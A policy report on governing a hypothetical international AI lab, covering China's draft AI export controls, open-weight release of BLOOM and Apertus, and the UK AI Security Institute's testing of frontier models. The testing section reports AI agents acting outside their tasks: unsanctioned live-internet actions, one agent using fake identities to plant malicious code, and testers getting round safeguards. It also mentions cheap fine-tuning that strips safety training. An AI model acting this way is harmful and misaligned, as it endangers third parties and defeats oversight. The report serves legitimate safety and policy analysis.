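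If a joint lab's Chinese member had to follow this procedure, the lab could not properly discuss a weight licence with a foreign buyer until Beijing had agreed in principle. The members would vote after the Chinese government's first decision, and the buyer might never learn what they thought.

Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) reported on 17 November that the consultation had closed, but law firms were still describing the changes as a proposal in early December. In *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), for example, Yulchon expected the ministries to fix the final scope after considering the comments. The previous revision took just over six months, from a draft on 2 January 2025 to a final version on 15 July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*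 (2025) for the latter date. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect in late April 2027.

### Publishing the weights

China's leading developers publish many of their models, so how export controls treat open release matters more there than in the United States. The commerce ministry addressed this in questions and answers carried by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, would fall outside the controls. A new release of a restricted model would count as an export, but the developer would receive an automatic licence, which the ministry says would basically mean approval on filing.

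Moonshot could therefore leave Kimi K3's weights online. It would still need a licence to sell unpublished training code to a foreign firm, because publishing a model's weights does not make public all the technology used to develop it.

| What the Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model |
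| Installs a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |

These rules would make it easier to give the weights to everyone than to one named hospital. The hospital's supplier would have to go through the ordinary procedure, but if a developer published the model, the hospital could download it the next day. This makes more sense if the government mainly wants to keep unpublished know-how in China than if it mainly wants to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals. ChinaTalk classes the controls on large models as primarily a protection of intellectual property. The ministry's security argument fits other entries better, such as the proposed ban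 on exporting technology for generating malicious code with AI.

Open release also depends on how automatic the licence turns out to be. Global Times repeats the promise of "immediate approval upon filing", but Akin notes that the ministries have not published all the details, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the proposed relief as an exemption already in force. Even if approval were instant, the government would learn of a release before it happened, and officials who disliked it could ask the developer to wait, as American officials did when they persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

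For now, a developer planning to publish a restricted model should probably register. An open licence permits use abroad, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. But the form also includes a question about the recipient, and a model that anyone can download has no specific recipient.

The ministry said it had consulted the main companies and taken account of their suggestions, but it did not name the companies or publish their views. ChinaTalk points out that developers with models above the limits have a reason to publish them before the rules become final. Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses building on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models face uncertainty about future releases.

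National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) says the proposals distinguish underlying capabilities, such as weights, from the products and services built on them. On biomedicine, it discusses whether a broad exclusive licence, or one with an option to buy, might count as a transfer of ownership. A foreign ministry negotiating a permanent licence to a model's weights could face the same question, so such contracts will need careful drafting.

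### A published number or a private letter

Unlike Lutnick's letter, the Chinese draft gave companies a month to object, does not restrict hosted access, and contains two numbers that developers can check before training starts. Foreign buyers can check them too, whereas Anthropic's customers had no way to predict the June order.

However, the Chinese system leaves officials some of the discretion that a private letter allows. The registration duty began without warning, and the ministry can extend it by notice. The ministry can also refuse an ordinary licence. The ranking test is hard to apply because a developer has to decide whether it needs a licence before releasing a model, while independent testers usually rank the model after its release.

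The fixed parameter threshold covers four models today but could soon cover most new flagships. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai to pass 2 trillion. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but it has set no timetable. The ranking test adjusts as models improve because it covers whichever models are in the top ten, but it would still include a model that is harmless by the standards of its time.

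Developers can also get around numerical thresholds. A company could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, or train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model might do most of what the larger one can, with training compute under 10²⁶ FLOP. MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for countries outside his proposed AGI project has the same weakness.

Training compute is also a weaker measure than uranium's enrichment percentage, because it records what the developer spent, and a later model may do more with less. Still, a number is useful for deciding who must look at a transfer. The members of the imagined lab could reserve every weight licence for a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and let management handle smaller ones, with some safeguards:

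- The count includes the compute of any larger model that supplied the training answers.
- A smaller model also goes to the members if it passes a set level in tests of dangerous capabilities.
- The number lapses after a year unless the members renew it, and until they agree on a new one, every weight licence needs their vote.

Under a two-thirds rule, the last safeguard would determine who benefits from a deadlock. If an old number stayed in force, A could keep it there alone. If the number lapsed, A would have to negotiate or accept a vote on every licence. The lab's director would have good reason to press for a deal before the paperwork accumulated.

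### Two rival governments and one model

Announcement No. 48 could accommodate a joint lab with a Chinese member. Exports for joint research that uses foreign resources would receive automatic licences. The ministry also promises further help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted, when they share technology, build capacity or write rules together.

The lab could still come under American control through its chips. On 16 November the United States began requiring a licence to export certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to control remote access to the chips, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc quan ngại về biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu chip*. The commerce secretary can add other countries. China's foreign ministry objected the next day and promised to protect Chinese interests.

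Suppose the lab plans to build its data centre in Malaysia, buy American chips and start from a checkpoint that a Chinese company trained in China. The United States could refuse to supply the chips or limit what Chinese engineers may do with them. The lab would also need a Chinese licence for the checkpoint, which China might grant only if the finished model stayed out of certain countries.

It is less clear whether the Chinese controls would cover a later licence of the weights to a Brazilian ministry. The Chinese ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and the finished weights would never have been in China. But Chinese authorities stopped the sale of Manus after it had moved to Singapore, and they would have a stronger claim over a model built on a Chinese checkpoint. The United States could also claim a say in the licence if it revived its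 2025 rule on closed models trained with advanced American chips.

If outsiders needed licences from two rival offices, the offices together would probably turn away more of them than either would alone. If each approved 80 of 100 applicants and both refused the same 20, 80 would get the model. Only 60 would if the offices refused entirely different applicants. Rivals are more likely to refuse each other's friends, so the number would probably be closer to 60.

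The founders could ask both governments to promise to approve, on filing, any transfer the members have voted for. China already proposes that procedure for open release and joint research, so Beijing would be extending its own proposal. Washington would need a new law and would have to trust a vote in which China took part. Without such promises, the lab could fall back on hosted access, but judging by the June order, Washington might interrupt that too. Open release would be the easiest way to get the weights to an outsider, since China would license it automatically and the American rule of 2025 exempts published weights.

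## BLOOM and Apertus, public models released to everyone

Two publicly funded AI projects have already chosen open release. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022, and Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025. Neither was a frontier model. Their makers could commit to openness before training because the models were unlikely to introduce dangerous new capabilities. A joint lab training a frontier model could not be as sure that its model would be safe to release.

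### How BigScience decided to publish BLOOM

BLOOM began with conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts most openly published models, and the two French bodies behind the national supercomputer Jean Zay. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), companies were then training most large language models in private. The organisers applied for computing time on Jean Zay, stressing openness, inclusion and responsibility.

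More than 1,200 people registered for the BigScience project, and the organisers could trace contributions from 365 of them. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the collaboration aimed to publicly release a large language model. The main public decision was therefore the award of computing time, which came before anyone had trained or tested the model.

The project's roughly 30 working groups decided by consensus, trying to settle the concerns of everyone who was affected by a decision or had relevant expertise before moving on. This was sometimes too slow because the computing time was available only for a fixed period, and Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own staff or money. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have succeeded without this help. A joint lab that relied on one sponsor to meet its deadlines might give that sponsor similar influence, whatever its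 voting rules.

### A licence that nobody could police

BigScience published BLOOM's weights so that people who had not helped build the model could study it. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs* that the group first considered banning commercial use but dropped the idea because "commercial" was hard to define and often had little to do with whether a use was harmful.

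BigScience wrote a Responsible AI License (RAIL) for BLOOM, which lets anyone use the model except for listed purposes. The drafters based the list on the uses that BLOOM's model card (a document on its abilities and limits) advised against, the views of participants from different disciplines, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act. *Stronger Together* (2023) describes how the project's ethical charter and the model card fed into the licence. Licences of this type forbid uses such as surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses.

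One clause of the BLOOM licence forbids users to publish the model's text without stating that a machine wrote it. When BigScience invited comments in yjernite's thread, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that the clause threatened his field. He studies ways to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship, and the method fails if the text is labelled as machine-written. BigScience promised to discuss the point. The clause was an obstacle for researchers who follow the licence, but propagandists could ignore it.

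Enforcement depends on the licensor. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which covers a later, general version of the licence, Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor warn that restrictions "might not be enough" to prevent misuse and leave the licensor to decide whether to act. That version also lets the licensor restrict a violator's use of the model, remotely or otherwise, but the licensor cannot remotely control a copy on someone else's computer. BigScience never became a legal entity and had no money for expenses other than computing, so it is unclear who would have sued.

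There seems to be no direct evidence of whether BLOOM's users obeyed the licence or whether anyone tried to enforce it. Two wider studies suggest that such terms have little effect. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from models on Hugging Face into about 136,000 software projects whose code ran those models. Licences with use restrictions carried over from model to project in only 0.4 percent of cases, and most of the projects had permissive licences.

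That figure shows only how often developers drop the restrictions, and a developer who drops them may still never do anything they forbid. Some developers might argue that their software only tells a user's computer to fetch the model, so the user accepts the licence directly. But if the restrictions disappear at almost every step, many users will never learn of them.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that 12.1 percent of the licensed models on Hugging Face used a RAIL-type licence, but they call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Software can detect that a program uses a model, but it has much more trouble detecting what the program uses it for. The researchers had no reason to exaggerate the problem, since they favour RAIL-type licences and one of them, Danish Contractor, helped to present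 BLOOM's.

### Apertus and the distance from the frontier

Apertus was released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model and does not list forbidden purposes. The full title of its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes the aim as "democratizing open and compliant" language models for "global language environments". "Compliant" refers mainly to the training data, including respect for website owners' objections to the use of their content.

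The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre granted Apertus time on its Alps computer. The report also acknowledges support from the management of the centre and of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich. This suggests that the managers of public institutions approved the project, although acknowledgements are weak evidence of who made the final decision. As a national project, Apertus did not need other governments to agree.

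BLOOM, released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters. Its organisers aimed to match the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described two years earlier. The larger of the two Apertus versions has 70 billion. Both are far below the 2 trillion parameters at which controls would begin under China's draft. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, but *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that by 2025 the strongest open models also came from wealthy companies.

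Apertus therefore gave criminals little that better published models did not already offer. BLOOM was a bigger step, because it gave people their own copy of a kind of model that had mostly been available only through companies. In both cases the makers could accept the risk without knowing exactly what the model could do.

A joint lab could not safely make the same promise. If its founding treaty required it to publish every model, the members would be approving the release of capabilities nobody had yet measured. They could instead promise to publish the test results and a description of the training data, and decide whether to release the weights only after testing.

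### Reasons to publish

Taxpayers have a claim on the AI projects they fund. In *Europe and Open Source AI* (Baker, 2026), Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of the Mozilla project, proposes that AI projects seeking EU money as open source should at least meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires the weights, the code and, where possible, the training data. Another standard, for digital public goods, requires all the training data. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that there is still no agreement on how open-source principles apply to weights. The founders of a joint lab would have to list what "open" covers, since a vote to release the weights need not include the training code.

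Baker also warns that a takeover or restructuring can turn publicly funded work to private ends. Intelsat's members privatised it after 37 years. If a joint lab were also privatised, the models it had already published would remain available to everyone.

But the taxpayers' claim belongs to citizens of the member states, who could also benefit through cheap hosted access. It is not a reason for the lab to give the model to a foreign company that paid nothing. Tan and colleagues note that when the public pays to run open models, companies that sell applications capture more of the value.

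A stronger reason for outsiders to want publication is that nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded model. Baker cites the American suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A hospital with its own copy of a model could have kept working through those 18 days. It would still have depended on others for the next version, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. That dependency is milder, because the supplier cannot withdraw the model already in use. Baker advises anyone who adopts a model they did not help develop to plan an exit.

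Publishing a model's weights also helps independent research. A university can examine the model's internal workings, alter them and repeat an experiment years later. A lab could allow much of this on its own computers, but it would then choose the researchers and might turn away its critics.

### Who could run a published frontier model?

The argument from fairness to poorer countries weakens as models grow, because larger models need more memory just to load. Each parameter takes two bytes in the common 16-bit format. The table assumes data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

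| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Chips needed to load it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, smaller version | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Apertus, larger version | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 352 GB | 5 |
| A model at China's proposed limit | 2 trillion | 4,000 GB | 50 |

Compression can cut these figures by half or more, usually at some cost in quality. Serving many users at once needs more chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips that AI needs. A ministry in one of the other countries could download a frontier model but would probably have to run it on foreign machines, whose owner could switch it off.

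A country without a large data centre can still run a smaller model on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages, as Gomes stresses. A joint lab could therefore do more for poorer countries by publishing small models than by publishing its best one. Tan and colleagues argue that weights are "inert" without the computers, staff and services to put them to use. They want public money to pay for running models as well as training them.

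### Could restriction make the world less safe?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that closing off open models without a supervised alternative may move the risk elsewhere. Users would turn to informal channels, rely more on foreign clouds or go to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of how people use AI.

His evidence comes mostly from related fields. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions on things they want and can get elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence about a model whose weights have never left the lab, because someone would have to steal a copy before anyone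 could smuggle it.

Gomes also accepts that subsidised, supervised cloud access would keep more users where someone can audit them. A joint lab could offer such access as an alternative. This would address his worry about hidden use, but not his worry about dependence on foreign infrastructure.

He proposes building controls into AI chips, so that a chip can prove what it has run and the most capable models run only on approved machines. Weights could then circulate more freely. But the hardware is still at an early stage, and older chips without such controls would stay in use for years, so a lab that published a dangerous model now could not count on them to contain it later.

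### What publication would cost the members

Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20, undermined a model's safety training. The researchers did this to both an open model and a closed one, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune the closed one through its API. Gomes concludes that restricting open models misses the central weakness. But a lab that hosts its model can refuse to offer fine-tuning, check the training data or close a customer's account, and it can't do any of this to a downloaded copy. The Centre for Future Generations reports that thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face.

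Once a model is public, the lab also cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. If testers find a dangerous flaw six months after release, the lab can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

The members would lose income too. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the model without paying to develop it, and competition will push the price towards the cost of running it. The lab could still sell support or reliability, but it could hardly recover the cost of training.

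Publishing the model would also weaken the reason to join. Suppose the imagined lab spends €1 billion on a model it has promised to publish. E's share is 8 percent, or €80 million. If E expects the other four to go ahead anyway, it can leave, save the money and download the same model as everyone else. Each of the others can reason the same way. Members would still get some things outsiders would not, such as a say in which languages the model learns, earlier access and staff who know how to build the next one. BLOOM and Apertus largely avoided this problem because each got its computing time from a single country.

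### Releasing in tiers

The usual compromise is to base the form of access on the evidence about each model, as in the Centre for Future Generations' three-stage plan for a European lab. Özcan and colleagues propose making all developers' models open in proportion to their demonstrated safety. Most models could remain downloadable, while research licences and sandboxes would be for models above a risk threshold that have clear scientific value.

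Under the proposal, government AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds and test methods. They could ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model's safety to supporting evidence. Specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry would help, much as a scientific advisory board advises the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban on new technology.

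Common thresholds matter because companies now judge similar models differently. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, which by July scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues use this contrast to show that protection is uneven. The contrast is also an argument for release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can freely download an equally dangerous one.

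A joint lab's rules could require it to host a new model first and publish it only after others had released an equally capable one. The wait might be short. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. The members would keep their advantage and income until then, and the release would add less to what criminals could already do.

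The rule has two weaknesses. It would let the least careful developer determine when the lab publishes, and it would require tests of specific dangerous abilities, not just general ones. R1's higher general scores did not show that it was as useful to a weapon maker as Opus 4. A lab that relied on overall rankings could publish a model that was average in most subjects but far ahead in a dangerous one.

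Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of open access, which would leave most of the world without them. Poorer countries would then depend on hosted access, and its terms would matter more to them than the lab's policy on openness.

### Airbus for AI and Project Tapestry

Two current projects promise openness at the frontier without settling this question. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) summarises a proposal by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle for an international public-private lab built on "open infrastructure". Public AI's team helped with Apertus, according to the Swiss report's acknowledgements. The summary gives no rule on when the lab would publish a model or who would decide. Tan and colleagues describe a multilateral structure of many national bodies, each organised as a public utility. "Open infrastructure"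 could therefore mean weights that anyone can download, as in the newspaper article that proposed giving the models away, or a public service that anyone can use, and only the service would let the lab withdraw a dangerous model.

Project Tapestry is further along. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it on 8 April to build a platform for training "frontier open models" across many sites. Yann LeCun, its chief science adviser, argued at a planning workshop that infrastructure tends to become open over time, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. The alliance also promises that participating countries will keep control over their own data, models and deployment. It could keep both promises by publishing a shared base model and letting each country decide whether to publish its adapted version.

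Tapestry uses federated training, in which each site trains on its own data and sends the others only weights. The AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* (2026) announced a first result on 1 September, in which four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models without moving their training data.

This method could help a joint lab whose members refuse to pool sensitive records, but it would make a later decision to withhold the model much harder to enforce. If every site holds the shared weights at the end of training, any site can publish them, and the other members cannot undo the release by voting against it. The members would have to agree on the terms of release and the security of every site before they first exchange weights.

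## The UK AI Security Institute's testing of American models

Anyone can test a published model such as BLOOM or Apertus. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a closed model, and at times in 2026 they also needed the approval of the developer's government. That year Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested several of the most capable American models, some before release and with safeguards off. It had no legal right to see any of them. In September Anthropic launched a model without letting the institute test it, and the White House reportedly asked American companies to hold back others.

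### What the institute could test

Britain set up the institute in November 2023. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, before and after release, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The minister described this as "voluntary collaboration" with developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a staff of about 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

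In April 2026 Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. The institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

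Computing time also affected the result. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. Testers with a lower limit would have judged the same model less dangerous.

A minister told the House of Lords that the institute also had access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before Anthropic launched them on 9 June, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A member of the Lords said that the testers had found ways round the safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. He asked the government to give the institute, which could advise Anthropic but not stop a launch, the power to delay or prevent one. The minister defended the existing regulators and did not say whether Anthropic had fixed the flaws before the launch.

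OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, a government spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) adds that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

| Model | When the institute had access | Safeguards | What the tests showed |
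|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early access in April; a newer version by May | Unknown | The model could finish a long simulated network attack |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before the launch on 9 June | On, at least when testers looked for ways round them | Some ways round the safeguards worked |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25 to 28 July, after the launch | Cyber classifiers off | Agents acted against real people outside the test |
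| GPT-6 Astra | Before its release in September | Cyber classifiers off | The model attacked simulated targets outside its task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before its launch on 1 September | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Unknown | Testing was under way on 12 October |

The institute's published results give the number of runs but not how many days it had access to each model. A minister told parliament that the government does not give a running commentary on which models the institute tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so outsiders cannot list the models it has not tested.

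It is also unclear whether a developer can stop the institute from publishing a result. In August the institute told OpenAI about an incident one day before OpenAI published its own account, so OpenAI had little time to review what the testers would say. The agreements may have different terms for routine test results. OpenAI and the institute both published the Astra result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* takes it from OpenAI's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model, and the institute published its own account on 28 September.

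### The June order and the September refusals

Under the American order of 12 June, the institute's testers would have needed a licence to continue their work on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Four days later the minister told the Lords that the institute had been able to test both models and that her government was in touch with Washington. She did not say whether testing had stopped.

On 8 July Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, said the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not dispute this, but Byrne may have meant British customers rather than the institute. By 25 July the institute was using Mythos 5. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that it could test the model even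 though the US government's review had limited access to selected American organisations. The order formally barred the testers for 18 days, but the public evidence does not establish whether they stopped work.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. It had given the model to similar American testers but not to the British institute, ITPro reports, citing the Financial Times. The institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. That suggests a rule about nationality rather than a punishment for the damaging report on Mythos 5 that the institute had published four weeks before the refusal. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, and had only just begun testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The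 Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Britain negotiated, and on 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

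Outside testers of a joint lab would have the same problem if the host could overrule the members. The promise to license whatever the members approve would therefore have to explicitly cover testers as well as customers.

### What testers learn

The Star reports that the institute has got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. Its staff therefore see some information that criminals would want. The institute also works with Britain's national security agencies. It argued in 2024 that this is an advantage of state testers, because they can use their special expertise and information to judge national-security risks. Other governments might see it as a disadvantage, because if C sent its own institute to test the imagined lab's model, C's intelligence services could learn how to use the model in an attack before the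 other members did.

A test's results can also come under export controls, even if the model does not. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that a frontier model's answers can sometimes count as controlled technology or technical data. Testing a model's chemical, biological or cyber capabilities before release could therefore transfer controlled information to the tester. The article is about foreign employees of American companies, but the same reasoning applies to a foreign institute.

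Suppose the imagined lab invites a Brazilian university to test whether its model can help someone design a pathogen. The weights stay in E's data centre, and nobody in Brazil can buy the model. But if the model gives a good answer, the university has received technical information that E may control, and the test could break E's law unless E has licensed it. Nobody can know in advance what the answer will contain, so E would have to license the test by subject and by tester.

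Test results can also leak. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) warns that leaked results could point attackers towards methods they would not have considered, and that detailed test methods could help them draw dangerous abilities out of a model. In *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), the British defence think tank RUSI weighs types of access against their risks and examines how adversaries could exploit them. The safest arrangement would have testers work and keep their notes on the lab's own computers, but the lab would then control any evidence against it.

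### Who answers for a test that goes wrong

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during the institute's runs of 25 to 28 July. In the worst of these, an agent running on Mythos 5 used fake identities to try to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute found no resulting harm.

If such an attack had damaged a company in a joint lab's member state, several parties could have blamed each other. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they must not do with it, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. The developers had allowed it to turn off their classifiers. In a joint lab, the members might also have voted for the test, and the host would have licensed it.

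The tester should normally be responsible for settings it chose, and the lab for dangerous behaviour that it knew about and did not disclose. Victims should not have to wait while the two argue, so the members could pay compensation from a common fund and later recover the money from whoever was at fault. A foreign university might be unable to repay much, so the lab could require insurance or let small testers work only on the lab's machines.

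Testers should also notify developers faster. The institute contained the incident on 28 July, within about an hour of discovering it, but OpenAI learned of it only on 3 August (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has since promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and notification with outside testers. A joint lab could require testers to report incidents within a day, since another tester might be using the same model with the same settings.

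Political accountability may be even slower. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that, after almost two months, the institute had not confirmed a meeting the committee requested in July. If members of parliament wait that long to question the institute, a foreign company would have little hope of getting answers through them.

Private testers have similar accidents, so the risk does not come only from letting a foreign government test a model. OpenAI describes a test by a security company, Irregular, in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website. The model was not supposed to have internet access, but a configuration error allowed it, and the model broke into the real site.

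### METR, embedded evaluators and university researchers

The British institute has asked METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and is independent of governments, to review the July incident, although they have still to agree on the scope. METR had already published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) reconstructed how about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An investigator needs the developer's records for that kind of work, and access to the model alone would not provide them, so a joint lab's testing agreement should cover logs as well as the model.

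In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators with enough access could see problems during training and internal use, months before a finished model reached an outside institute. But evaluators who share an office with the staff they judge may come to depend on their goodwill. They would be more independent if another body paid them and the company could not choose their replacements.

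A university researcher with an ordinary account can test a model only after its release, with safeguards on, and the company can close the account. The institute stresses that the configurations it tested in July are not commercially available, so an ordinary user could not have repeated the experiment.

Ordinary accounts are still useful because researchers can use them to test how safe the product is for its users, without being chosen by the company. The institute examined Fable 5 before its launch, but Amazon's researchers found another way past the model's safeguards once it was on sale. A few testers with special access will miss things, so the lab should not ban customers from publishing safety research or close their accounts because of what they find.

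### What the national institutes could share

The British institute belongs to a group of government AI institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute's blog lists agreements with Australia and Germany, and joint tests with its American counterpart, CAISI. In July the two institutes published an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. Publicly available weights make joint testing easier because governments do not need the developer's permission.

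Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposes rules for what the British and American institutes should share with the network. She first asks whether the information might belong to a company, and then whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, although they might share it with a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

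| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Early safety research | Access to unreleased models |
| Standards for tests and risk management | Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Test results before a model's release |
| Testing software | Detailed test methods | Weights and company secrets |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after a model's release | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

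She argues that sharing would lead to common standards, which spare companies from conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to the most lenient country. More institutes could also work on the same problems. Her main objection is that companies might withhold information if an institute passed it on, and the British institute would have no remedy because access is voluntary. She also worries that institutes that share all their methods might repeat the same mistakes, because nobody would test a model differently.

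Thurnherr treats Britain as one of the two countries with privileged access. The events of September 2026 make that doubtful, because Britain could lose its access at Washington's request. Her advice to share the most sensitive material only with trusted allies fits American policy better than the network's interests. Under her advice, other countries would get common standards but would have to rely on British and American judgements about models they cannot examine before release.

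A joint lab would need to change her scheme. Members need to see the results before they can vote sensibly on a release, but her rules would keep those results from the network. Members could receive the scores and specialists' conclusions, while the model's most dangerous answers stayed on the lab's machines. After release, the lab could send the network a summary and the test methods that are safe to share. A member's own institute should not pass the full results to its partners, since those partners may include governments that the other members have refused.

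### Who should choose the testers

If the imagined lab's members had to approve every tester by a two-thirds vote, A could block any tester on its own. The votes would also take time. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5, so a six-week approval would take up half the time between the two launches.

Letting management choose the testers would be faster, but the director would have a reason to invite ones who are quick, polite and unlikely to delay a sale. MacAskill's draft treaty has a related weakness, since it would let the United States choose the testers.

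The members could instead approve a list of testers in advance, along with the conditions for each kind of test. Each member would nominate one tester, and the others could reject a nominee only with a two-thirds vote. A could then no longer block B's nominee alone. Management would arrange dates and computing time, but would have to admit any tester on the list before a major release. It could suspend a tester immediately for a security breach, and the members would vote within fourteen days on whether to remove the tester permanently. Removal would also require a two-thirds vote, so A and B could not remove a critical tester by themselves.

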